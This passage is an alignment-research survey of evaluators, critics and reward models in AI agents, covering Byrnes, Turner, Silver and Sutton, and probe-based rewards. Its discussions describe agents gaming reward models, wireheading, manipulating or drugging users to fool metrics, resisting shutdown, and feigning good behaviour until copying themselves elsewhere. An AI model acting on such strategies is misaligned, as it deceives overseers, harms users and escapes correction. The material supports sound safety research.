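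LeCun's critic can have several parts but predicts total discomfort, while Byrnes's assessors predict particular reactions. Separate predictions let the steering system respond to the body's present needs. For example, after a large meal, it could reject the thought of curry even though the assessors' predictions about the taste had not changed.

Byrnes's account also suggests how a fixed steering system could respond to ideas that did not exist when it evolved. Genes cannot specify which brain cells will come to represent "unpaid tax bill". But if that thought often precedes a stress reaction, an assessor can learn the connection, and the steering system can then respond to the assessor's output.

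Schultz and colleagues' dopamine recordings fit the general idea of a learned critic, but they do not test the whole arrangement. The account remains a theory of how the brain's parts work together.

### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

LeCun gives only brief examples of drives that would make an agent kind. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) tries to make them concrete enough to build. People would watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether people nearby are happy, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict a weighted sum of the ratings, with pain counting against the total. The designers would then freeze this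 "Prosociality Score Model" and put it in the intrinsic cost.

The questions leave things out, so even a perfectly accurate network would have a problem. In Byrnes's example, an AI straps people into beds and gives them heroin, and they thank it repeatedly. He rates the scene 10 on each of the four questions about good things and 0 for pain, for a total of 40 with equal weights. A pleasant dinner party might get 9 for interaction, 10 for company, 7 for happiness and 3 for praise, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 28.

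A real network would also make mistakes on scenes unlike those it learned from. Byrnes imagines an AI that discovers it can raise its score by watching films of happy people. It begins to make its own films and eventually finds that certain strange textures produce extremely high scores. The designers never collected ratings for such images, so the network never learned to score them correctly.

The critic must also generalise, because it learns from costs the agent has already experienced but judges plans that may be completely new. Suppose the warehouse robot considers a third route, through a storeroom it has never entered. The first two steps cost 3 each, and the critic wrongly predicts no further discomfort, although the floor is flooded and the true remaining cost is 20. The planner compares a predicted total of 6 with the long route's 9 and chooses the storeroom, where the true total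 is 26.

Byrnes argues that the agent's search makes both problems worse. A planner looks for unusually high scores, so it tends to find whatever its evaluators overrate, as DDPG's actors do.

Experience corrects errors in the critic but not errors in the frozen network. After the robot enters the flooded room, the intrinsic cost rises and the critic learns to predict it, so the robot avoids the room. When the AI watches its strange film, the frozen network outputs a high score, as the critic predicted, so the agent learns to watch the film again. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents exploited frozen reward models in the same way.

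New ratings could correct the network's mistakes, but LeCun's rule that nobody may modify the intrinsic cost would forbid this. The rule also protects good drives from corruption, so designers who relaxed it would need to ensure that the agent could not make the changes itself or prevent people from making them.

Byrnes separately objects to drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity because an agent that must keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from unplugging the charger. Removing those three drives would not be enough, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from staying switched on and controlling more resources.

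The labelled-video scheme is Byrnes's guess at what LeCun meant, and LeCun may have something better in mind. Byrnes also concedes that an agent would not necessarily seek out whatever its intrinsic cost favours, just as he does not seek out heroin. Still, his objection shows that listing empathy among the drives leaves the hardest part of the design unfinished.

### Finding the right concept inside the world model

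A world model that predicts human behaviour well may already contain better concepts of happiness and pain than a video classifier. The problem is connecting the evaluator to those concepts. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, proposed proxy matching, in which a simple innate signal helps locate the right learned concept.

For example, a newly hatched bird might have an innate signal that crudely detects large moving things nearby. As its brain learns about the world, it develops separate concepts for the bird's mother, the wind in the reeds and the sun. Over the first day, the detector's activity might have a correlation of 0.8 with the concept of the mother, 0.3 with the reeds and 0.1 with the sun. The brain would attach its reward to the concept with the highest correlation, the mother. An evaluator built this way can be more accurate than the signal used to find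 it. The bird could now recognise its mother when she was standing still, which the crude detector could not do.

The method depends on the right concept being available at the right time. Goslings raised by Konrad Lorenz followed him because he was the moving thing they saw after hatching. A machine could similarly attach its reward to the wrong concept if happy people always appeared on a screen during the matching period. Even a correct match would not stop the agent from searching for unusual situations that activate the concept without satisfying it.

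*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen and co-authors, 2022) proposes inferring a person's goals from a world model's predictions about that person. The world model is trained only to predict observations. An "Agentometer" would find the part of the model that represents a particular person, the operator, and estimate how the operator acts in different situations. A "Utiliscope" would then infer which utility function best explains those actions. Finally, a planner would search for actions that lead to sequences of latent states with high utility.

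The inference favours goals that are simple and that the operator pursues well. In its basic form, each possible utility function U gets a weight:

weight = 2^(−K(U)) / p(U)

K(U) is the number of bits needed to describe U, and p(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by that measure as the operator. Suppose the operator makes a cup of tea and spills some milk. "Wants tea" takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,000 would do as well, so its weight is about 0.98. "Wants hot water" takes only 8 bits, but one policy in 100 would do as well, so its weight is 0.39. A goal that includes spilling exactly that much milk might fit better, with only one policy in a million doing as well. But if it takes 40 bits to describe, its weight is below 0.000001, so the method treats the spill as a mistake. Gillen and co-authors expect a practical version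 to need a different balance between simplicity and skill.

A utility function defined over latent states, unlike one that scores video, can distinguish happy people from a film of happy people, provided the world model represents the two differently. But nobody knew how to identify all the agents that a neural network represents. The Agentometer might pick out a chess program or even a thermostat, which have simpler goals than a person and may pursue them more effectively. One reader of the proposal asked whether anyone who could build an Agentometer would still need the rest of the proposal, since they could look for the preferences that become active when the system thinks about its operator.

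Gillen and co-authors tested the idea only with a very small example. By the end of the project, Gillen thought the main difficulty was that learned parts of the system might develop goals of their own. One co-author had come to doubt that an agent with this architecture would reach general intelligence.

### Editing the critic

Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, suggests changing the critic directly. He thinks people's preferences are mostly the outputs of a critic in the brain. If so, a similar machine would store its values in one place. Designers could prompt the machine to think about human flourishing and then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. The critic would then give higher scores to plans involving those concepts.

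The result would depend on which concepts were active in the machine when the designers made the change. Suppose the prompt activates the concept of smiling at 0.9 and the concept of good health at 0.3. If the designers strengthen each concept's connection in proportion to its activity, the critic will assign three times as much value to smiling as to good health. The designers would need to understand the machine's concepts to notice this. Herd acknowledges that his proposal does not solve that problem, or the problem of deciding what the machine should value.

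The edit might also wear off, because a critic learns to predict reward and will gradually correct any value that the rewards do not support. If designers raise a predicted value to 10 and the actual reward is always 0, then with a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction will fall to about 1.2 after 20 experiences. Herd worries about such shifts in values. To prevent this shift, the designers would have to change the rewards as well or stop that part of the critic from learning.

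In a discussion of the proposal, one commenter doubted that the critic contains all of a person's values. Heroin would excite the brain's reward system, yet most people do not want it, and the commenter argued that the actor stores this aversion. Herd replied that the critic also contributes, because it makes a very negative prediction when a person thinks about withdrawal and poverty. If those consequences never come to mind, the critic may rate the drug highly. A readable critic would therefore show designers how an agent evaluates particular thoughts, but they would also need to know which thoughts it will have.

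### The Era of Experience dispute

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the most capable agents will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as exam results or a patient's heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion of a proposed action. An expert who undervalues a new idea will teach the agent to avoid it. People can still provide reward by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. Such reports might reward flattery less than the instant ratings OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

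A single measurement would not make an agent do what each user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. The agent maximises the network's output, while training on the user's feedback adjusts the network to increase the user's satisfaction.

Suppose a user asks an agent for help getting fitter, and the reward is a weighted average of steps and sleep, each on a scale from 0 to 10. At first, steps have 90 per cent of the weight. A plan with late-night walks that scores 10 for steps and 3 for sleep gets 9.3, while a gentler plan that scores 7 and 8 gets 7.1. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network changes the weights to 50 per cent each. The late-night plan now gets 6.5 and the gentler one 7.5, so the agent recommends the gentler one instead.

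Silver and Sutton think this kind of correction could also prevent disasters. If an agent began to turn the world into paperclips, people's concern would change its reward before it went too far. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could cheat on every measurement the network might choose. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep. In the example above, the agent would then score 10 for steps and 10 for sleep, so its reward would be 10 whatever the weights. He compares a network that chooses among 100 such measurements to a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which every choice is dangerous. Adding the user's satisfaction to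 the reward would give the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into giving good ratings.

Silver and Sutton's answer depends on people noticing the problem and changing the reward in time. Byrnes accepts that developers can do this with present agents by switching them off, correcting the reward and trying again. Christiano and colleagues' experiments with continuing feedback support that view. But an agent that plans well enough might expect the correction and prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until it had copied itself elsewhere. The disagreement is largely about whether people will notice serious faults while they can still fix them.

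Neither side has tested its position with an agent powerful enough to resist correction. Byrnes's examples show that many obvious rewards are exploitable, but they do not prove that every reward the network could learn is dangerous. Silver and Sutton describe their network in only a few paragraphs and do not specify how it would recognise feedback that the agent had manipulated.

Limiting the agent to short-term rewards would reduce its incentive to gain power over people, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main advantage. Starting with a language model might also help. Byrnes thinks that today's language models are often kind because they learned to imitate people, and that an agent trained only by experience would lack this starting point. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build agents without any human data, according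 to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If Byrnes is right, any decent behaviour in such an agent would have to come from its rewards and environment.

### Proxy failure in brains

Supporters of these designs can point out that people have innate drives and learned values, and that many people are kind. Whether this shows the design works depends on what the design was meant to achieve. Evolution favoured drives that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and those drives now lead some people to overeat or take addictive drugs. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) discusses both as cases in which the brain pursues a proxy for evolutionary fitness in ways that reduce fitness.

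Drugs are a particular problem for a system that learns from prediction errors. If a drug triggered the error signal directly, the signal would not fall to zero as it does for expected food, and the critic's prediction could keep rising with every dose.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that the brain's main protection is its variety of goals. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus serve hunger, thirst and mating, and the striatum acts as a "parliament" that settles conflicts between goals. In their account, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal. Their article is a commentary that draws on earlier research and doesn't directly test this explanation.

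Having several drives does not keep an agent balanced if it can always gain more by serving one of them. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between company and safety. If company is worth 3 per unit and safety 2, the best plan puts all 10 units into company. If each drive instead has a set point of 5, and the penalty is the squared distance from it, the best plan gives 5 units to each. Set points can therefore keep drives in balance, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger. They do not protect anything the designers left out, such as the interests of people whose welfare affects none of the drives.

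Learned values can also oppose an innate reward. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, even though the drug would feel good. Some people with addictions take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, to change their own future rewards. Byrnes points out that this is good from the person's point of view but would worry the designer of an AI. An agent that rejects its built-in reward might avoid acting on a mistake in it, or might remove the drive that was meant to keep people safe.

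Byrnes notes that sociopaths also experience hunger, pain and curiosity, and that treating them well does not make them care about others. These drives are therefore not enough to produce kindness, even in a human brain. Most people seem to have other innate signals that make kindness and friendship rewarding in themselves, but nobody knows exactly what those signals are. Byrnes suspects that they depend partly on what a person is thinking, in which case a designer could not reproduce them with a reward based only on outward behaviour.

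## The dispute over agents that aim at high evaluations, from 2022

LeCun's proposed agent would carry out whichever plan its evaluator scored best. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that designers should not build capable agents that aim for a high score. In this design, which he called grader-optimisation, an actor proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor's main or only goal is a high score. Critics replied that any agent that plans must score its plans somehow, and that Turner's alternative therefore has much the same weakness.

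### Turner's argument

Suppose designers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train an actor to seek plans that the grader scores highly. Turner's argument then runs as follows:

1. The actor aims at a high score. Diamonds matter to it only because plans that make diamonds often score well.
2. The actor can choose from an enormous range of plans, including many that no person has imagined.
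3. Any grader that people can build will greatly overrate some of those plans.
4. A capable actor that searches for the highest score will find such plans and prefer them to honest ones.
5. The agent will therefore carry out a plan that fools the grader, and it will not make many diamonds.

For example, an honest plan might make 100 diamonds and score 100. Another plan makes none but contains an argument so persuasive that the grader gives it a million. The actor picks the second plan, which is the right choice for an agent that aims at the score.

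The grader could be a calculation inside the agent, such as a prediction of how Albert Einstein would rate the plan. The actor only needs to find a plan for which this calculation gives too high a rating, and does not have to tamper with anything, as it would in wireheading.

The argument depends most on the claim that every grader has such errors, which Turner supports with examples rather than a proof. He argues that even if a panel of enhanced humans spent 5,000 years judging each plan, some plan would impair their judgement and make them give it a huge score. One critic answered that the panel could spend the first 4,999 years improving its methods and then refuse to score any plan it could not judge safely. Turner replied that this would fail unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an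 actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

He thinks a simpler goal would not help much, because a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers still has to score every plan that a very capable actor might invent. The problem is milder if the actor has only a few possible actions. It disappears if the grader gives 1 to a single plan that the designers wrote themselves and 0 to everything else, but that grader can't help them find a new plan.

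Turner contrasts two imaginary schoolboys. "Evaluation-child" wants to carry out whichever plan his mother would rate highest for hard work and good behaviour, while "value-child" wants to work hard and behave well. At first, both study. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher. He finds that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Once he is far more intelligent, he discovers that drawing strange marks on a blackboard makes the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for those marks, because drawing them is not hard work.

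### Graded in training or aiming at the grade

Turner does not object to grading an agent during training. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, the simulated robot's controller learned to do backflips from the reward model's scores. Once trained, it could do them without predicting or pursuing those scores. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may be directed at doing a backflip rather than at getting a high score.

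An agent's behaviour in training may not show which goal it has learned. Suppose a video game always puts a coin at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that reaches the coin may have learned to get coins or to go right, and designers can find out only by moving the coin. Similarly, they would need situations in which aiming at diamonds and aiming at high scores require different actions to tell which of the two an agent is doing.

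Byrnes thought at first that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change. Byrnes pointed out that an agent can use scores to choose its plans without making plans about its scores. A hedonist does make plans about his scores, by looking for whatever will produce the best feelings. Turner then clarified that using a grader is not enough to make an agent a grader-optimiser. If he considers five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is aiming at a good day, not a high rating from his own judgement.

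The table applies the distinction to four kinds of system.

| System | Evaluator's role when the system acts | Which description fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant trained on a reward model | None | Graded in training |
| DDPG actor | None, once training ends | Graded in training, through the critic's gradient |
| Best-of-n selection | Picks the highest-scoring answer | The whole system selects for high scores, but the actor need not aim at them |
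| Tree search with a value network | Scores the imagined outcomes | The agent optimises the evaluator's output |

An actor can exploit its evaluator without aiming at a high score. For example, DDPG's actors drift towards actions that their critics overrate, and Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom actor exploited its simulated game although it did no planning. The actor's aim matters more after training. An actor that has learned a few exploits may keep using them, but a capable agent that aims at a high score will look for new ones whenever its situation changes.

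### Whether the problem has only moved

Value-child also has to compare plans, and his way of comparing them can be wrong. Critics imagined an "almost-value-child", whose mother accidentally taught him to value challenging tasks that require hard work. He enrols in increasingly hard courses, and his grades fall. His mother doesn't get what she wanted, even though he hasn't fooled any grader.

The same could happen with diamonds. If designers reward an agent for showing them diamonds, but sometimes mistake pictures for diamonds, the agent may learn to value pictures of diamonds. If it learns to value clear, pretty stones, it may fill the world with quartz. Suppose it can make either 100 diamonds or a million pieces of quartz, and values each piece of quartz as much as a diamond. It will make the quartz, and the designers will be as disappointed as if it had fooled a grader. The critics conclude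 that the conflict between actor and grader has become one between the agent and its designers.

Whether something counts as an error also depends on who judges it. An agent that values diamonds might find a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones. If its concept of a diamond allows impurities, the process is a good idea by the agent's own standards, though its designers may see it as a loophole. One critic compared this with a person who values saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that computers can simulate their minds later. Evolution "trained" people to care about living bodies with genes, but the person may sincerely believe that the plan saves lives.

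Designers who want an agent to hold a value directly must also decide which value, and reward the right behaviour during training. A grader has the advantage of letting designers leave some questions open. If they do not yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give higher scores to plans that help them decide. An agent that already values diamonds might resist if the designers later chose sapphires.

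The critics also thought Turner had imagined a poor grader. A better one would examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and would give low scores to plans that involve looking for its errors. It would also reject plans that make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader. Turner's supporters answered that this is safe only if the grader rates some honest plan above every deceptive one, because otherwise the actor still has a reason to choose a deceptive plan.

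### Turner's answers

Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural in a follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Grader-optimisation needs both an actor that aims at the score and a grader that the actor can't fool, while his alternative needs only an agent that aims at diamonds.

Critics doubted that instilling a value directly involved one requirement fewer than grader-optimisation. They argued that designers must judge an agent's behaviour accurately to avoid rewarding the wrong things and instilling the wrong value, and that designers who can do this already have a good grader. The best answer is that instilling a value requires them to judge only the situations that arise in training, whereas making grader-optimisation safe requires them to judge every plan a highly intelligent actor could think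 of. But accurate judgements in training are not enough if the agent learns a value that agrees with them there and differs elsewhere.

Turner also argues that values don't have to be exact. He describes a person's love of candy as thousands of small influences on behaviour, such as reaching for candy when it is in view. Someone who lost a few of these would still like candy. Likewise, two people fanatical about diamonds would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, even if one preferred pink stones and the other white. These examples show that some differences are harmless, but the quartz example shows that others are not. Turner has no general test for telling them apart in advance.

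His most distinctive claim is that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will try not to fool itself. For example, an agent that values diamonds might be able to simulate a superintelligence that would trick it into believing that a plan makes many diamonds. If the agent can predict this, it will also predict that running the simulation produces no diamonds, so it will work on its manufacturing process instead. A grader-optimiser would run the simulation, because being fooled would raise the score. The two designs do differ in this way, but reflection protects the agent only from mistakes that it would recognise as mistakes. An agent that thinks quartz is diamond will not predict that making quartz is a failure.

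One critic pointed out that people have values of the kind Turner describes and still join cults or adopt crazy ideologies. Turner replied that other people had usually designed those ideas to be persuasive. The critic thought that many such ideas came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI thinking as much as a whole society might come across even more. The critic also worried that an AI that searched all possible plans would outcompete one that did not. Turner believed the opposite, because an agent that searches everything must spend effort protecting itself from the worst things it might find.

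Turner concedes that an agent with bad values would still be deadly. To instill good ones, he proposes rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, though he says this leaves open questions. He also sketches a program for an agent that values diamonds. It generates five changes to its current plan, accepts one that scores higher on its diamond evaluation, and repeats until it finds no more improvements. This program also moves towards plans with higher evaluations. Its safety depends mainly on how often the changes it considers include one that the evaluation badly overrates.

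In one long exchange, a critic and a supporter of Turner's view eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better. The supporter still thought direct values were more promising, while the critic preferred graders for tasks where people do not yet know what they want.

### How robust an evaluator must be

An evaluator is adversarially robust if it scores inputs correctly even when something has searched for inputs that fool it. The online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* began with doubt that this was necessary. Chatbots need robustness because some users try to break them, but it was unclear why a well-designed agent would attack its own evaluator. One participant answered that the agent's planner would, because planners search for whatever the evaluator scores highest.

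The participants tested this with "Liemonds", imaginary fakes that an agent's evaluator scores as diamonds. Suppose a year's work produces either 100 diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds, and the evaluator gives one point for each. An agent that compares the two plans will make Liemonds, but an agent with the same evaluator will make diamonds if it never thinks of making Liemonds.

One side thought the agent would probably not think of making Liemonds. In training, it earned reward for getting diamonds, so it learned habits such as studying geology or asking at jewellery shops. Those habits lead to real diamonds, and making Liemonds takes different steps. The agent's planner also works on whatever goal the rest of the agent gives it, so if the goal is "find diamonds", the planner has no reason to look for flaws in the evaluator.

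The other side replied that an intelligent planner combines what it knows in new ways, so an agent that can think of opening a printing shop to make money can also think of printing counterfeit notes. Familiar habits might rule out 995 of 1,000 plans for making Liemonds, but a good optimiser is built to find the remaining five. Designers could restrict the search further, but the agent would eventually stop producing the original ideas they wanted it for.

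The two sides also disagreed about what continued training does. Suppose the actor finds a new flaw in the evaluator every 100 training steps, and human labels take 50 steps to correct it. One participant argued that each discovery rewards the actor for trying odd tricks, while the correction changes only the evaluator, so the habit of trying tricks could survive even though each trick stops working. The other participant expected the habit to fade, because ordinary ways of making diamonds earn reward much more often. Designers could penalise the actor whenever the evaluator turns out to be wrong, but this might discourage useful exploration.

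Both sides agreed that an agent optimises its evaluator's output if it uses tree search to compare many possible outcomes and takes the action with the highest predicted value. So the dispute is mainly about agents that use their evaluators more selectively.

FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses which parts of a system most need to be robust. It describes "helper" systems, such as a learned evaluator, that assist in aligning a main system. It presents flaws in the helper, which can give the main system the wrong aims, as a greater concern than an aligned main system that outsiders can trick. In the paper's subjective ratings, every approach considered carried some risk that the main system would exploit its helper. The risk was low to medium for imitation learning and high for many other approaches.

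### Choosing the highest-scoring faces

One participant in the Liemond discussion used generated images to show how a flawed evaluator could still be useful. A program generates 10,000 pictures of faces, and a classifier that can be fooled picks the five it rates most face-like. The participant bet that all five would still look like real faces. Images that fool the classifier exist, but a generator trained on faces almost never produces them.

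The result would be different if the program drew from all possible images in proportion to the exponential of their scores. An image that scored 100 would then be about 10³⁹ times as likely as one that scored 10, so even extremely rare errors could dominate the draws. The discussion gave the example of an agent that chooses among possible futures by this rule, and both sides accepted that it would need a robust evaluator.

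With an ordinary generator, the outcome depends on how often it produces an image that fools the classifier. If one image in a billion does, a batch of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such an image, and a batch of a billion has a 63 per cent chance. If the rate is one in 1,000, a batch of 10,000 will contain about ten, enough to take all five places if they outscore every real face.

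Training the generator on the classifier's scores would raise that rate, much as Chi and colleagues' student model learned to exploit a frozen discriminator. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve is closer to the example because the model that wrote the answers did not change. That curve rises before it falls, so picking from familiar proposals can delay the problem for a long time without removing it.

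Researchers could settle the question for a particular agent by keeping its evaluator fixed, having the agent consider more and more plans, and asking independent judges to check the plans the evaluator rates highest. They would need to repeat the test after further training and in new environments, since both can change which plans the agent proposes. The participants did not run such a test. They disagree partly about whether agents capable of original work will still propose mostly familiar kinds of plan.

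### Parts trained for different purposes

Byrnes warns against taking too literally the idea, often repeated, that a GAN's generator "tries" to fool its discriminator and the discriminator "tries" not to be fooled. The designers want good images, and a better discriminator does not always help produce them. A perfect discriminator would give the generator no gradient to learn from, so the whole system would get worse even though the discriminator had become better at its own task.

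Byrnes makes the same point about critics, arguing that an agent with a perfectly accurate critic would probably try to take control of its reward signal. He uses himself as an example. He believes that if he had an electrode in the right part of his brain, using it would feel extremely important to him, but he doesn't crave one. He explains that his world model correctly predicts the reward, but his brain's critic hasn't learned to expect it. If he tried the electrode, the critic would learn, and he would become addicted. He is therefore glad that his critic is inaccurate about this, and he would build an AI the same way.

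One objection is that developers usually test their algorithms in settings where an agent can't reach its reward signal. A more accurate critic may look like a pure improvement there, so developers could select algorithms that would wirehead in settings where the agent can reach the signal. Byrnes agreed that such tests would teach developers little about the problem, and he considered wireheading a plausible but not inevitable failure.

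Byrnes's point weakens the inference from how one part of an agent learns to what the whole agent pursues, because a critic's scores may train an actor without giving the agent the aim of raising those scores. But parts with different objectives can also exploit one another. In Turner's example, a person's desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help other people. This familiar kind of motivated reasoning uses the person's altruism to gain support for the purchase. Turner expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such conflicts among its values, though he has not shown how.

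## Evaluators that read a language model's own activations, from 2024

The reward models used to train chat assistants are usually large language models that score an answer as text. But a model that processes an answer often represents useful facts about it in its activations, such as whether a claim is likely to be true. A probe can turn those activations into a score with little computation. Since 2024 researchers have used such scores to choose between answers and to train actors. Training on these scores is disputed because developers also want to use probes to check what a trained model is doing, and the training may make a probe useless for this.

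### From activations to a reward

To train a probe that detects false claims, researchers collect text in which each claim is labelled true or false and run it through a language model whose weights stay fixed. At a chosen layer, the model produces a list of numbers, h, for each token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function σ:

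p = σ(w · h + b)

Suppose h contains only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights w are 0.8 and 0.5, and b is −0.3. The total, called the logit, is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the probe gives the claim a 69 per cent chance of being false. If the claim is labelled false, training adjusts w and b to raise that figure. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises it to 73 per cent. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the rule is the same.

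To use the probe as an evaluator, researchers run the actor's new text through a model and give the actor the probe's output as a reward, or as a penalty if the concept is unwanted. They can use either the probability or the logit. Raising the logit from 3 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.998, so an actor rewarded with the probability would gain little from that change.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, points out that an ordinary reward model ends with a step like a probe, a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. But training a reward model usually changes the whole network, while training a probe changes only the weights in the sum.

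Because the final step is a sum, the reward splits exactly into contributions from the network's parts. Nadaf tested whether the parts that contribute most to the reward also change it most when their activations are swapped. For about 695 pairs of answers, he swapped one part's activations between the better and the worse answer and measured the change in reward. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other. A designer therefore can't rely on the contributions alone to explain why a bad answer received a high reward.

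### Reward models built from hidden states

Q-probe, a 2024 method cited in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), used a small probe to choose among a language model's candidate answers. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also chose among candidate answers, using a reward model made only of linear layers. It scores each token's hidden state (its activations at a layer). This model outperformed text-based reward models with less than 0.005 per cent of their parameters, which would be fewer than 400,000 for a text-based model with 8 billion.

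Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a probe to provide the reward during training. Their judge checked answers to science questions against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They compared three ways of getting a judgement from the same model: having it write a verdict, comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", and applying a linear probe to its hidden state. The table shows how well each method matched the labels of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

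| Size of judge | Written verdict | "Yes" or "No" probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The smallest model's probe matched GPT-4o better than the largest model's written verdicts did. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on GPT-4o's labels and the other two methods were not. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on those labels, the score for its written verdicts rose to 0.71, still well below its probe's.

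The 1.7-billion-parameter probe was then used to train an actor. It scored each answer by averaging the probabilities that the answer met each criterion, weighted by the criterion's importance. For example, an answer with a 0.9 probability of meeting a criterion with weight 3 and a 0.4 probability of meeting one with weight 1 would score 0.775. Training raised the actor's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An actor trained on written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.594, and that judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time as the probe.

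### Value-like signals inside language models

A probe can also act as a critic. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference learning to train a probe to predict whether a model would eventually answer a problem correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights. The probe's predictions before the model had written anything were only moderately good, but they barely got worse when fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs remained. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons".

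They also found a small set of "dopamine neurons" that track the temporal-difference error from one paragraph to the next. They measured this error as the change in the model's success rate when it finished each partial solution several times. If the rate rose from 30 per cent before a paragraph to 80 per cent after it, the error was 0.5. In their examples, the neurons' activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake. Schultz had recorded a similar pattern in biological dopamine neurons, which became more active after unexpected juice and less active when expected juice didn't arrive.

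To test whether the value neurons matter, they set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. In one of these layers, zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy on school-level word problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than four points.

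Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The neurons they selected may simply be ones with unusually large activations, which many computations could depend on. A pruning method that takes activation size into account also lowered accuracy, to 48.2 per cent in one layer. Even if the neurons predict success, the model may not be choosing its words to raise the prediction.

### Four probes for false claims

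Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used four probes to make Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods. They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in the model's answers and looked them up on the web, and the probes learned to imitate its labels. The system works as follows:

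1. The actor, which starts as a copy of Gemma, writes an answer.
2. A localisation probe marks each span of text that makes a checkable claim.
3. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. In the tests, the system acted on claims above 0.7.
4. In a separate context, the actor decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
5. If the actor retracts the claim, a retraction probe estimates the probability that the response resolves the error. If it offers a correction, a correction probe does this instead.
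6. The original Gemma reads the response and rates whether it is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of these two ratings and the probe's score.

Retractions and corrections need separate probes because a good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction also has to supply the right fact. Retracting is easier, so an actor could earn reward by only retracting. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the reward during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

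Multiplying the scores makes it harder to earn a high reward by exploiting only one of them. A response with a probe score of 0.8, a legibility of 0.9 and a topic rating of 1 earns 0.72. A garbled response that exploited the probe to score 0.99 but had a legibility of 0.1 would earn only about 0.1.

The two reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the actor could not raise its score by changing its own activations. However, the frozen copy shows only how the original model represents the text, not whether the actor itself represented a claim as false when writing it.

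### A 58 per cent fall in hallucinations

The full system reached the 58 per cent fall by choosing the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. The fall has three parts. For every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the trained actor makes about 90 without any help. Placing retractions and corrections in the answer as the actor writes it lowers the number to 55, because the actor becomes more careful after seeing them. Another 13 are successfully fixed or retracted, which leaves 42.

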